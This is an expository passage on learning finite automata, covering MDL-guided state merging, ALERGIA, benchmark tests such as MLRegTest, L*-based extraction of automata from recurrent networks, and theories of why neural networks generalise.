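We usually choose λ by experiment. We set aside part of the labelled sample, learn one automaton from the rest for each of several values of λ (for example 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), and keep the value whose automaton makes the fewest errors on the strings we set aside. We can then learn a final automaton from the whole sample with that λ.

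The held-out labels contain mistakes too. With 2% noise, even the true rule will disagree with about 10 of 500 held-out labels, and that number typically varies by about 3 by chance. If one automaton makes 10 errors and another makes 12, the difference is too small to show which is better, and the smaller automaton is the safer choice. Because we used these strings to choose λ, we need a third set to estimate the final error rate.

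Held-out data can't reveal systematic labelling mistakes. If a faulty logger marks every string ending in 00 as negative, the same false labels appear in both the training and held-out data. A learner can describe them with a few states, so both MDL and the held-out test will favour a machine that includes the fault.

### Merging by frequency: ALERGIA

ALERGIA, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina introduced in 1994, instead tolerates irregular data by learning a probabilistic automaton. Such an automaton gives each string a probability rather than accepting or rejecting it. ALERGIA needs only positive strings and their frequencies.

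The algorithm builds a prefix tree and counts how many strings reach each state, how many stop there and how many continue with each symbol. Two states can merge if these shares are similar enough. Suppose that n₁ strings reach one state and f₁ of them continue with a given symbol, while the other state has counts n₂ and f₂. ALERGIA treats the states as different if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

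This is a Hoeffding test, named after Wassily Hoeffding's bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. The user chooses α, which limits how often the test separates states that are really the same. ALERGIA applies the test to the frequency of every symbol and of stopping, then repeats it for each pair of states that folding would merge.

If α = 0.05 and 1,000 strings pass through one state and 100 through the other, the threshold is about 0.18, so the states can merge if their shares are 50% and 60% but not if they are 50% and 70%. One stray string changes the share at the state with 100 strings by about one percentage point, so it rarely blocks a merge, whereas one false label can always block a merge in RPNI.

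When only 10 strings reach the second state, the threshold rises to 0.47, and the state can merge with almost any other state. A smaller α also raises the threshold, which leads to more merges and a smaller automaton. Lowering α therefore has much the same effect as raising λ.

Soubki and Heinz used ALERGIA to label strings by training one automaton on the positive strings and another on the negative ones, then choosing the label whose automaton gave the string a higher probability. They note that ALERGIA has a guarantee similar to RPNI's. As the sample grows, it identifies any deterministic probabilistic automaton with probability one, in time polynomial in the size of the sample. ALERGIA ran so slowly in their experiments that they obtained only 11,136 of the 13,680 planned results.

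A learner that uses only frequencies can also miss a rule that it could find from labels. Suppose the positive strings are random 50-symbol strings with an even number of 1s. After almost any prefix, of even or odd parity, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the last symbol depends on the parity so far, and by then each branch of the tree holds a single string. ALERGIA will therefore merge the Even and Odd states. The same happens with the negative strings, so the two automata are practically identical and the classifier does about as well as chance.

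Other tests balance size and fit more directly. *Flexible State-Merging for learning (P)DFAs in Python* describes software that offers ALERGIA alongside a likelihood-ratio test and MDI, which keeps a merge if the loss of fit is small relative to the number of states it removes.

### How well MDL has guided the search for DFAs

Adriaans tested MDL on the Abbadingo One problems by using code length to choose the merges in an otherwise standard evidence-driven algorithm. Unlike the list of exceptions above, his code for the data uses two counts for each state, the number of binary strings up to the maximum length that end there and the number of those that are in the sample. The length of this code is the number of bits needed to pick out the sample strings.

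This version solved seven of the sixteen problems. Ordinary EDSM solved the same seven and four more. Adriaans concluded that MDL "is not a very reliable guide for the compression of a DFA". But the Abbadingo labels contained no errors, so the test did not measure how well MDL tolerates noise. It compared two ways of ordering merges, and EDSM's simple count of matching labels worked better.

In *Using MDL for Grammar Induction*, Adriaans and Jacobs (2006) gave two reasons for such disappointing results. MDL scores the automaton as a whole, so it may do worse than a method that can easily measure the local evidence for each merge. It is also extremely sensitive to exactly how the code lengths are calculated. They proved that a single merge can shorten the code while making the automaton a worse description of the data.

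Adriaans and Vitányi use an example based on parity to explain how this can happen. The positive strings are the first half, in alphabetical order, of all 10-symbol strings with an even number of 1s. There are 256 of them, and all begin with 0. With the DFA code used above, three automata compare as follows.

| Automaton | Bits for the automaton | Bits to pick the 256 strings from those it accepts | Total |
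|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | about 15,500 | 0 | about 15,500 |
| Parity, 2 states | 6 | 507 | 513 |
| Parity and "begins with 0", 4 states | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A search that moves from the tree to the parity machine shortens the code by about 15,000 bits but worsens the fit. The parity machine accepts 512 strings of length 10, while the sample contains only those that begin with 0. The tree captured this restriction, but very wastefully. The four-state machine captures it in few bits and has the shortest code of the three. Along this path, the code gets shorter at every step, while the fit goes from perfect to poor and back to perfect.

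Adriaans and Vitányi measure fit by how typical the sample is of the strings the automaton accepts, not by accuracy on held-out strings. If the 256 strings had been a random half of the even-parity strings, they would have had no further pattern, and the parity machine would have fitted as well as the tree.

The misleading step occurs because the prefix tree's code is far longer than necessary. A short program could print that tree, so most of the 15,000 bits saved come from dropping an inefficient encoding. If we wrote every candidate in its shortest form, a sufficiently large saving would always mean a better fit, but no algorithm can find the shortest form of every candidate. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* (Adriaans and Vitányi, 2009) shows that the hypothesis with the shortest total code has almost the best fit, although a search may never reach it, or may reach it without our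 knowing.

It is therefore risky to stop a search early just because the code has become much shorter. A sensible compromise is to choose merges with EDSM, run it in several ways, and compare the finished automata by code length or held-out error.

Two different rules can tie for the best total. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata with Signed Examples* (Smiles, 2021), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, gives a sample with five positive strings (ab, ef, ij, op and uv) and five negative ones (b, f, j, p and v). One two-state DFA accepts a vowel followed by any number of consonants, and another accepts any number of vowel–consonant pairs. Both total 93 bits under the thesis's encoding.

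A three-state machine scores 91 bits, but Smiles rules it out because it accepts only finitely many strings and so, he argues, does not generalise. It does generalise a little, since it accepts all 25 combinations of the five vowels with the five consonants, and MDL alone would have selected it. A two-bit difference is weak evidence, though, and labels for abb and abab would distinguish the three machines.

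## Testing whether the learner found the rule

Every learner described so far can return a machine that fits its sample and is still wrong. If we have both the learned machine and the target as DFAs, we can check exactly whether they agree. We run the two side by side from their start states and follow every symbol from every pair of states we reach. If one state in a pair accepts and the other rejects, the symbols on the path to that pair form a string that the machines classify differently. If we reach no such pair, the machines recognise the same language.

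The search always ends, because a three-state machine and a two-state machine have only six pairs of states. For the three-state machine that RPNI built from the sample with 10111, the search finds an error after two symbols, because that machine accepts 10, which parity rejects.

We usually lack one of the two DFAs. The target may be a program that we can run but not read, or the learner may be a neural network, whose internal state is a list of numbers. In either case, we have to test the learner on strings.

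### A test procedure

The simplest test uses strings of the same lengths as the training strings. It excludes the training strings themselves, because a learner that had memorised them would label them correctly. Half the test strings should be positive, since otherwise a learner that gives every string the same label can score well. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) balances the labels by choosing each with equal probability and then generating a string to match. If a learner makes no errors on N such strings, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N, or 0.3% for 1,000 strings. This bound applies only to strings generated in the same way.

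The way strings are generated can spoil the test. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of all strings over a 64-letter alphabet that contain aa. Suppose we build positive strings letter by letter, choosing with equal probability among the letters that still allow a positive result. Two a's in a row are unlikely until the last two positions, where the generator has to put them if they have not yet occurred. Nearly every positive string then ends in aa, so a learner that looks only at the ending would pass. Making all positive strings of a given length equally likely fixes this.

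The next test uses strings longer than any in the training set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) starts its test set with the next string after the longest training string. If the longest training string has seventeen a's followed by seventeen b's, a set of 2,000 test strings runs from eighteen of each letter to 2,017 of each.

A test can miss a failure if it leaves out strings that are both long and almost valid. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The LSTM learned the same language from strings with up to 21 of each letter and handled valid strings correctly up to 72 of each, more than three times the training length. From 73 on, it accepted strings with one b too few, apparently because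 the count in its memory was slightly inaccurate.

We can test the learner on almost valid strings by using pairs of strings that have opposite labels and differ by one edit (one symbol inserted, deleted or replaced). Suppose the alphabet is {a, b, c, d} and the target accepts strings with at most one a, but the learner accepts strings with up to three. Random negative strings of length 25 have about six a's on average, so the learner rejects most of them and has an accuracy of 95.5% on a test set that is half positive. At length 40 its accuracy rises to 99.8%, so testing on longer random strings makes the wrong rule look better. In each one-edit pair, the positive string has one a and the negative string has two. The learner accepts both, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%.

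If we can ask for labels, we can easily make such pairs by taking a labelled string and trying single edits until one changes the label.

Finally, if we know the size of the target's smallest DFA, we can compare it with the size of the learned machine, after minimising that machine to remove duplicate states. Because the smallest DFA for a language is unique, a difference in size proves that the learned machine is wrong on some string, even if it passed every other test, though a match does not prove that it is right.

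The failures point to different causes.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Errors on the training strings | The learner could not fit the data, or it treated some labels as mistakes |
| Correct on training strings, wrong on new ones of the same length | The learner stored examples, or the sample was too small |
| Correct at training length, wrong on longer strings | The rule works only up to a limit, for example because a loop is missing or a count drifts |
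| Correct on random strings, wrong on pairs one edit apart | The learner relies on a rough cue that usually accompanies the label |
| Learned machine too large | It keeps apart prefixes that belong together |
| Learned machine too small | It has merged prefixes that belong apart |

When a network fails, we also need to know whether the data were sufficient to learn the target. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) used RPNI to check this. If RPNI recovers the target, the data were sufficient, at least for a learner that considers only regular languages. RPNI's results suggested that the data were sufficient in almost all the experiments on languages that forbid certain subsequences (symbols in a given order, not necessarily adjacent). For languages that forbid certain substrings, they suggested this in only a third of the experiments, but that third included simple cases in which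 recurrent networks struggled, so a lack of data does not explain those failures. If RPNI fails, we learn much less, because another learner may succeed on the same sample.

### MLRegTest

The MLRegTest benchmark applies the tests for new strings, longer strings and edited pairs to 1,800 regular languages. The languages use alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 letters, and their smallest DFAs have between 2 and 613 states, with a median of 11.

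van der Poel and colleagues designed the languages instead of generating automata at random. When they tried random generation, about 88% of the automata on average recognised "strictly local" languages. To classify a string in such a language, we only have to slide a short window along it and look for forbidden substrings. A learner could therefore do well on random automata without being able to connect distant symbols. The benchmark has 16 classes of languages, including some that depend on symbols far apart, some that require counting up to a threshold, and some that, like parity, depend on the remainder when a count is divided by a fixed number.

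Each language has a training set of 100,000 strings, half of them positive, with equal numbers of each length from 20 to 29. The smaller training sets of 10,000 and 1,000 strings are subsets of it. There are four types of test set, and the edited pairs form the "adversarial" ones. No test string occurs in the training data.

van der Poel and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network on every language and training size, 21,600 networks in all. Three were recurrent: a simple network, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has a simpler system of gates than an LSTM. The fourth was a transformer, which relates the positions of a string to one another directly instead of reading it with a single running state. The table gives their average accuracy.

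| Test set | String lengths | Choice of strings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short random | 20–29 | random | 0.944 |
| Long random | 31–50 | random | 0.888 |
| Short adversarial | 20–29 | pairs one edit apart | 0.781 |
| Long adversarial | 31–50 | pairs one edit apart | 0.734 |

Replacing random strings with edited pairs lowers accuracy by about 15 points, while using longer strings lowers it by only about 5. The score of 0.781 is also less impressive than it looks, because a network that gives both strings in a pair the same label still gets one of them right. A network can reach that score with only 56% of pairs fully correct.

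The length test is fairly easy, since its longest strings are less than twice as long as the longest training strings. The LSTM whose counting failed at 73 would have passed a test with that limit.

The GRU did best, scoring 0.976 on short random strings, 0.966 on long ones and about 0.845 on both adversarial sets. It had at most 15,000 parameters, while the transformer had more than a million. The GRU's lead may partly reflect the training settings. Van der Poel and colleagues chose one group of settings for each kind of network by testing a limited range of options on 32 languages, which gave the GRU a learning rate a hundred times that of the other networks.

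The number of states in the target predicted difficulty poorly. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.10 overall, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the number of states rose. The strongest correlation, −0.50, was for GRUs trained on 100,000 strings and tested on short adversarial pairs.

Parity-like languages had the lowest average accuracy of any class, 77.0%, although some can be recognised by an automaton with only two states. One of these languages contains every string over a 16-letter alphabet that has an even number of a's. After training on 1,000 strings, the GRU scored 99.96% on the long adversarial test and the transformer 80.92%, while the LSTM and the simple recurrent network did no better than chance.

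### State merging against neural networks

Soubki and Heinz ran RPNI, EDSM and ALERGIA on 1,140 of the languages in MLRegTest. They excluded the languages with 64-letter alphabets because a software error had corrupted those files. They then recalculated the networks' scores for the same 1,140 languages. In another experiment, they added short strings to the merging algorithms' training sets, up to 25 positive and 25 negative for each length from 1 to 19. This added a median of 875 strings per language, out of a possible 950.

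| Learner | 1,000 strings | 1,000 plus short strings | 100,000 strings | 100,000 plus short strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPNI | 0.589 | 0.744 | 0.650 | 0.796 |
| EDSM | 0.607 | 0.756 | 0.655 | 0.811 |
| ALERGIA | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.660 | 0.637 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.708 | not run | 0.797 | not run |
| GRU | 0.668 | not run | 0.837 | not run |
| Two-layer LSTM | 0.682 | not run | 0.864 | not run |
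| Transformer | 0.637 | not run | 0.749 | not run |

The networks were clearly more accurate on the original training sets. With 100,000 strings, the two-layer LSTM had an average accuracy of 0.864, compared with 0.655 for EDSM. The merging algorithms did especially badly on edited pairs. Across all training sizes, they averaged 0.718 on short random strings but only 0.539 on short adversarial ones, which is barely better than guessing.

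With the short strings, EDSM reached 0.756 using fewer than 2,000 strings in total, about ten points more than it achieved with 100,000 long strings. This fits the earlier explanation that the original sets did not contain characteristic samples. ALERGIA gained little and lost accuracy on the largest set. It relies on frequencies, so a few well-chosen strings help it less.

EDSM's score of 0.756 is higher than any network's score with 1,000 strings, but the networks didn't get the short strings, so the comparison doesn't show that EDSM is better when data are scarce. Soubki and Heinz left testing the networks with the short strings to future work, and no later study seems to have done it. The networks might improve as much as EDSM did, or hardly at all.

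Some indirect evidence suggests that short strings help networks too. Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on shorter strings and found that they could learn to count modulo a number, as van der Poel and colleagues note. The two studies also used different test data, so this does not isolate the effect of string length. The existing comparison shows only that networks perform better than merging algorithms when short strings are missing.

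The current version of MLRegTest reports higher network scores, such as 0.939 for the GRU with 100,000 strings. It includes the 64-letter languages and probably uses different strings. Soubki and Heinz describe the benchmark's generator as choosing uniformly among the transitions at each state, a method that van der Poel and colleagues now reject because of cases like the aa example. The newer network scores are therefore not directly comparable with the older scores for state merging.

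Soubki and Heinz also compared the number of states in the learned machines with the number in the targets. About three quarters of the learned machines were too large, about a quarter were too small, and only 2.5% had the right number of states. On average, EDSM's machines had 60 times as many states as the target, and RPNI's had 92 times as many. A few huge machines raise these averages, and the medians were about 7 and 13 times. The averages were highest for parity-like languages, at 231 and 311 times.

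For EDSM and RPNI, larger machines were less accurate. Among the few machines with the right number of states, mean accuracy was 0.89 for EDSM and 0.94 for RPNI, and the median was 1.00 for both. So most of these machines were right on all or nearly all test strings, but some were badly wrong. Reporting how many languages a learner recovers exactly would separate these cases, which average accuracy combines.

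### Learning a DFA by asking questions

We cannot count a neural network's states in the same way. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes DFAs and recurrent networks as the same general kind of machine, but a recurrent network's states are vectors of real numbers, of which there can be infinitely many. To compare a network with a target DFA, we can try to extract a DFA that behaves like the network.

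Angluin's L* algorithm can do this by learning a DFA from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a string and the teacher returns its label. In an equivalence query, the algorithm submits a proposed DFA, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA misclassifies.

L* keeps a list of prefixes and a list of continuations, and queries the label of every prefix followed by every continuation. If two prefixes followed by the same continuation get different labels, they need different states. For parity, L* starts with the empty continuation and queries ε, 0 and 1. The string 1 has a different label from ε, so it becomes a second state, and L* queries 10 and 11 to find where that state's transitions lead. These five strings determine the parity machine, and they were also enough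 for RPNI.

The earlier language in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three shows why L* also needs equivalence queries. The labels of the five strings now fit a two-state machine that accepts only strings without a 1, so L* proposes that machine. The teacher rejects it and might return 111. L* adds the prefixes of 111 to its list. The strings 1 and 11 had seemed alike, but their labels differ when another 1 is added to each, so L* adds 1 to its continuations. This separates three states, and the next proposal is correct.

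Each DFA that L* proposes is a smallest one consistent with all the labels obtained so far. If the target is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, L* ends with the target's smallest DFA. It runs in time polynomial in the number of states in that DFA, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### A trained network as the teacher

*Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. We can easily answer a membership query by running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are hard because we cannot list all the vectors that the network might reach.

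They divide the space of vectors into a small number of regions and treat each region as one state. This gives a rough second DFA to compare with the one L* proposes.

1. Explore strings symbol by symbol, recording which region the network reaches and which state the proposed DFA reaches. Stop extending a string when it reaches a region already visited.
2. If the network and the proposed DFA label a string differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
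3. If two strings reach the same region but different states of the proposed DFA, find a continuation for which that DFA gives them different labels. Run the network on both extended strings.
4. If the network disagrees with the proposed DFA on either extended string, return that string as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region contains vectors that behave differently, so split it and explore again.
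5. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, accept the proposed DFA.

The method works well on networks that have learned small automata. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita languages, a standard test set. One of these languages consists of all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For each network with perfect training and validation accuracy, the method extracted the correct DFA in under a second.

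### An email checker with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. A valid address has a name made of letters and digits, an @ sign, and another sequence of letters and digits. It ends in .com, in .net, or in .co. followed by two letters. The alphabet has 38 symbols. A DFA with 13 states, including a rejecting state it can never leave, can recognise this language.

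The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but extraction revealed mistakes within seconds. The network accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains an @ sign. 5x.nem also lacks a valid ending.

The negative training strings included altered versions of valid addresses, with up to nine characters added, removed, changed or moved. These near misses were not enough to teach the network that every address needs an @ sign. In 400 seconds, random search found no counterexample beyond the sample address supplied at the start. A random string over 38 symbols ends in .net only about once in two million tries, so uniform sampling hardly ever produces strings like these.

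The extracted automaton was also very different from the intended one. L* produced a DFA with 134 states after 178 seconds and could not complete another within the time limit. This DFA was almost useless as a description of the network, since its accuracy on the training set was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

The misclassified strings are the most reliable result of this audit, because anyone can run the network on a string such as 25.net and confirm the mistake, whether or not the extracted DFA is accurate.

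### What extraction cannot establish

If extraction finds no mistakes, the evidence is weaker. Step 5 compares the proposed DFA with a simplified version of the network, and both can be wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two does not guarantee that the DFA matches the network.

Accepting a DFA too early can make a network look much simpler than it is. Weiss and colleagues normally take two precautions against this. They divide the network's state space into many regions at the first split, and they check some additional strings before accepting a proposed DFA. They tested removing both precautions on ten LSTMs that had learned random 10-state languages with perfect test accuracy. With the precautions, the extracted DFAs had 10 states on average and agreed with the networks on all the strings checked. Without them, the search stopped too soon, and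 the DFAs had an average of 1.7 states and agreed with the networks only about 55% of the time.

We should test an extracted DFA against the network on new strings, including long strings and pairs of strings that differ by one edit. If the DFA passes and we have the target DFA, we can check exactly whether the two DFAs accept the same strings. Our evidence that the extracted DFA matches the network still comes only from testing.

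Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine proposed in 2018 to answer equivalence queries with random strings alone. This works for any kind of network because it doesn't need access to the internal vectors. It also gives a PAC-style guarantee about strings from the chosen distribution, but it can miss rare strings, as happened with the email checker.

Some networks also compute languages that no DFA recognises. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to recognise balanced parentheses, which can be nested to any depth. Each DFA could describe the network only up to some depth, but their method produced a series of DFAs that were correct to increasing depths, up to eight. Random search reached a depth of only two in the same time. The method then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

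A large extracted DFA is also hard to interpret, because L* treats every irregularity in the network's answers as part of the rule. Weiss and colleagues extracted DFAs from LSTMs that had learned 10-state targets imperfectly, with about 74% test accuracy. Raising the extraction time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the DFAs' average size from 116 to 810 states, but their agreement with the networks on the training strings rose only from 85% to 90%. Most of the extra states recorded small irregularities in the networks' answers.

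## Why these guarantees do not carry over to neural networks

When a two-state machine fits 72 random strings, the fit is evidence that it has found a rule, because such a small machine would almost certainly fail to fit arbitrary labels. A neural network's fit is much weaker evidence. Before training starts, its designer fixes the number of weights, which are the values that training adjusts. There are usually enough of them to fit almost any labels, so a perfect fit does not show whether the network has found a rule or memorised the examples.

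### Fitting random labels

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random class, so there was no rule linking pictures to labels. They trained standard image networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. With the same settings as for the true labels, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On new images they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

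The same networks predict well after training on the true labels. Training error is low with both true and random labels, so it doesn't distinguish learning a rule from memorising the examples. Zhang's team also switched off three common methods of preventing overfitting, including a penalty on large weights, and the networks still predicted well on the true labels. With the methods switched on, most networks could still fit random labels.

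The random-label experiment counts against the idea that training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent and that the Occam bound applies to that smaller class. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a small class cannot fit random labels, so the training error on them would have been high.

The number of weights gives no useful bound either. The GRU in the MLRegTest experiments had up to 15,000 weights. At 32 bits each, these have 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln|H| is about 333,000. With 100,000 training strings, the finite-class bound on the error rate is 3.3, but an error rate can never exceed 1. For a transformer with a million weights, the same calculation gives a bound of 222.

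Anyone who trains a network on labelled strings can repeat the random-label test by shuffling the labels and training again. If the network also fits the shuffled labels, its perfect fit to the real labels is not evidence that it learned a rule.

### Most weight settings give simple functions

The main reply is that a large network can store a table, but training rarely produces one when a simpler function fits. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this preference for simpler functions a soft inductive bias, because it favours some solutions without ruling any out. His example is a polynomial with very many terms and a penalty that rises with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the fitted curve is a line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the fit uses the higher powers and the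 curve passes through every point. So even a polynomial can fit noise perfectly and still generalise from structured data.

A network needs no explicit penalty to have a preference of this kind. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, trace it to the way weight settings correspond to functions. Many settings make a network compute the same function, so if we choose the weights at random, each function f appears with some probability P(f). They argue that these probabilities are extremely uneven and follow the bound

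P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound holds because a probable function always has a short description. Suppose a short program can describe the network's design and how we draw its weights. We could use that program to calculate P(f) for every function and build the code that is shortest on average, which uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. The shortest description of f therefore has at most about that many bits, plus a constant for the network's design. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1. No algorithm can compute K(f), so researchers estimate it, usually with a compression method, and the constant a allows for this.

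The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but a simple function can still be rare. It also doesn't prove that a network has any bias, because it would hold even if all functions were equally likely.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity bias in a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions had low complexity. According to a curve fitted to the counts, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, each would appear about once in 3 × 10³⁸ draws.

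Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened this bias to test whether it makes networks generalise. They did so by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which in some networks makes complex functions more common. They trained a narrow-range and a wide-range network on 64 of the 128 inputs until both fitted the training data perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. The wide-range network did clearly worse on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit that data did no better than chance.

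The wide-range network still had a strong bias, since its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. In the narrow-range network, the probability of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions grows, so random weights produce functions of all complexities about equally often. The right level of complexity can then be determined from the training data. In the wide-range network, the probability falls more slowly than the number of functions grows, so random weights mostly produce complex functions.

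Mingard and colleagues also capped the complexity of the functions a learner could return. Raising the cap above the target's complexity steadily increased the uniform learner's error, as the Occam bound for a growing class would suggest, but barely changed the narrow-range network's error. With a strong enough bias, adding more complex functions to the class does little harm.

### A guarantee based on the bias

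The Occam bound can give each function its own share of δ, as it did earlier for machines of different sizes. If the shares follow P(f), a consistent function has error at most (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m. A PAC-Bayes bound uses the combined probability of all the functions that fit. We write this total as P(U). It is the chance that random weights would label the whole training set correctly. If a learner picks among the fitting functions in proportion to P, its average error ε satisfies

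−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If all labellings were equally likely, P(U) would be 2⁻ᵐ and the bound would be slightly above one half. A network without any bias would then have no better guarantee than a prefix tree.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) for networks trained on 10,000 images from three collections. They grouped each collection's ten classes into two, so guessing gives an error of about 0.5. The table shows results for a convolutional network, a standard design for images, and a fully connected network, which has no special structure for images.

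| Images | Convolutional: error | Bound | Fully connected: error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The bounds are loose, and those for CIFAR-10 are close to useless, but they rank the three collections correctly. Working backwards from the bound of 0.134 gives a probability of roughly 2⁻²⁰⁵⁰ that random weights would label all 10,000 digits correctly, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for coin tosses. In MDL terms, the network's bias compresses the labels from 10,000 bits to about 2,050.

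When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the true error. P(U) can therefore be used to tell labels that follow a rule from random ones, unlike training error or the number of weights. Wilson notes that Zhang's team later proposed making this distinction as a test for any measure of generalisation, and that PAC-Bayes bounds pass it.

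Wilson also describes a bound based on the compressed size of the trained network. For one network with millions of weights, this gave an upper limit of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error. Such a bound is useful only if the network compresses extremely well, because a million weights at 32 bits each would again give a limit above 100%.

### Simple by whose measure?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of this kind appeal to simplicity without a theorem like the one in the classical theory. The classical theorem is about classes of functions, and they know of no robust result that connects the simplicity of an individual function, which depends on the encoding, to good prediction.

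The difficulty remains with PAC-Bayes bounds. Like the Occam bound, they hold for any prior fixed in advance, so a high P(U) leads to low error whatever kind of function the prior favours. Simplicity matters only in explaining why P(U) is high for real data, and that explanation assumes that real targets are simple in the same sense as the functions the network favours. Valle Pérez and colleagues state this assumption openly. It is plausible for images of digits, but it is a claim about the world, and the same bias would harm generalisation on targets that are not simple in this sense.

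A network's bias towards simple functions is not necessarily a bias towards automata with few states. In the seven-input network, a function's probability was also related to how sensitive its output was to changes in the input. Parity needs only two states, but by this measure it is one of the most complex functions on seven inputs, because flipping any input changes the answer. The bound on P(f) is consistent with this, since it allows simple functions to be rare.

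### Random networks and trained ones

P(f) describes networks with random weights, so the PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to trained networks only if SGD finds each function that fits the training data about as often as random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this an informal assumption. They compared the two sets of probabilities directly only for the seven-input network, and found close agreement with some scatter. They used two variants of SGD because the other methods they tried, including plain SGD, did not reach zero error on this task.

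Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing a prediction with the functions that 1,000 training runs found. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the quantity the Occam bound started from. For each level of complexity, they multiplied this probability by the prior to get the prediction. It matched the main trends in both the narrow-range and the wide-range network.

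Wilson mentions a more direct test, in which researchers drew random weights until they fit the training data. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the network's design, although training can add preferences of its own. On larger image networks, Mingard and colleagues found that a wider initial range also raised test error, but they could not calculate the full prediction. They say that their method is unlikely to explain the benefits of careful tuning or of the features networks learn, and that why networks generalise so well is not yet fully understood.

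### Which clue the network uses

All these bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. The seven-input experiments have only 128 possible inputs, so they can't be used to test how a network handles longer strings. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) studies how a preference for simplicity affects a network when the distribution changes. An example often contains several clues to its label, and some may be unreliable elsewhere. A photograph of a water bird usually shows water, but a network that relies on the water will fail when the bird is on land.

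Their account treats a network as an MDL learner. With N training examples, it picks the rule with the lowest value of

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to state the rule and D is the average number of bits per label that it loses compared with the best possible prediction. L is a fixed cost, while the second term grows with the data. Suppose three rules have the following costs.

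| Rule relies on | L | D | Total for N = 1,000 | N = 20,000 | N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 10,100 | 100,100 |
| Shape | 2,100 | 0.1 | 2,200 | 4,100 | 22,100 |
| Shape and watermark | 10,100 | 0 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |

The learner uses colour with up to 5,000 examples, shape with 5,000 to 80,000, and both shape and the watermark with more than 80,000. If only shape is reliable under new conditions, going past 5,000 examples helps, but going past 80,000 does harm.

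Marty and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in handwritten images with added colours and watermarks. They calculated the sample size at which the preferred clue should change, then varied the sample size to find when it did. Across their test conditions, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, partly because it considers only rules that use separate clues, but the networks shifted gradually from one clue to another.

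To measure L, Marty and colleagues trained a network on data in which only one clue was informative and added up its excess prediction errors, in bits, until it had learned the clue. A clue is therefore "simple" if this network learns it quickly. This definition avoids an arbitrary choice of encoding, but it also makes the theory less ambitious, because predicting how a network will learn several clues together requires first measuring how it learns each one alone.

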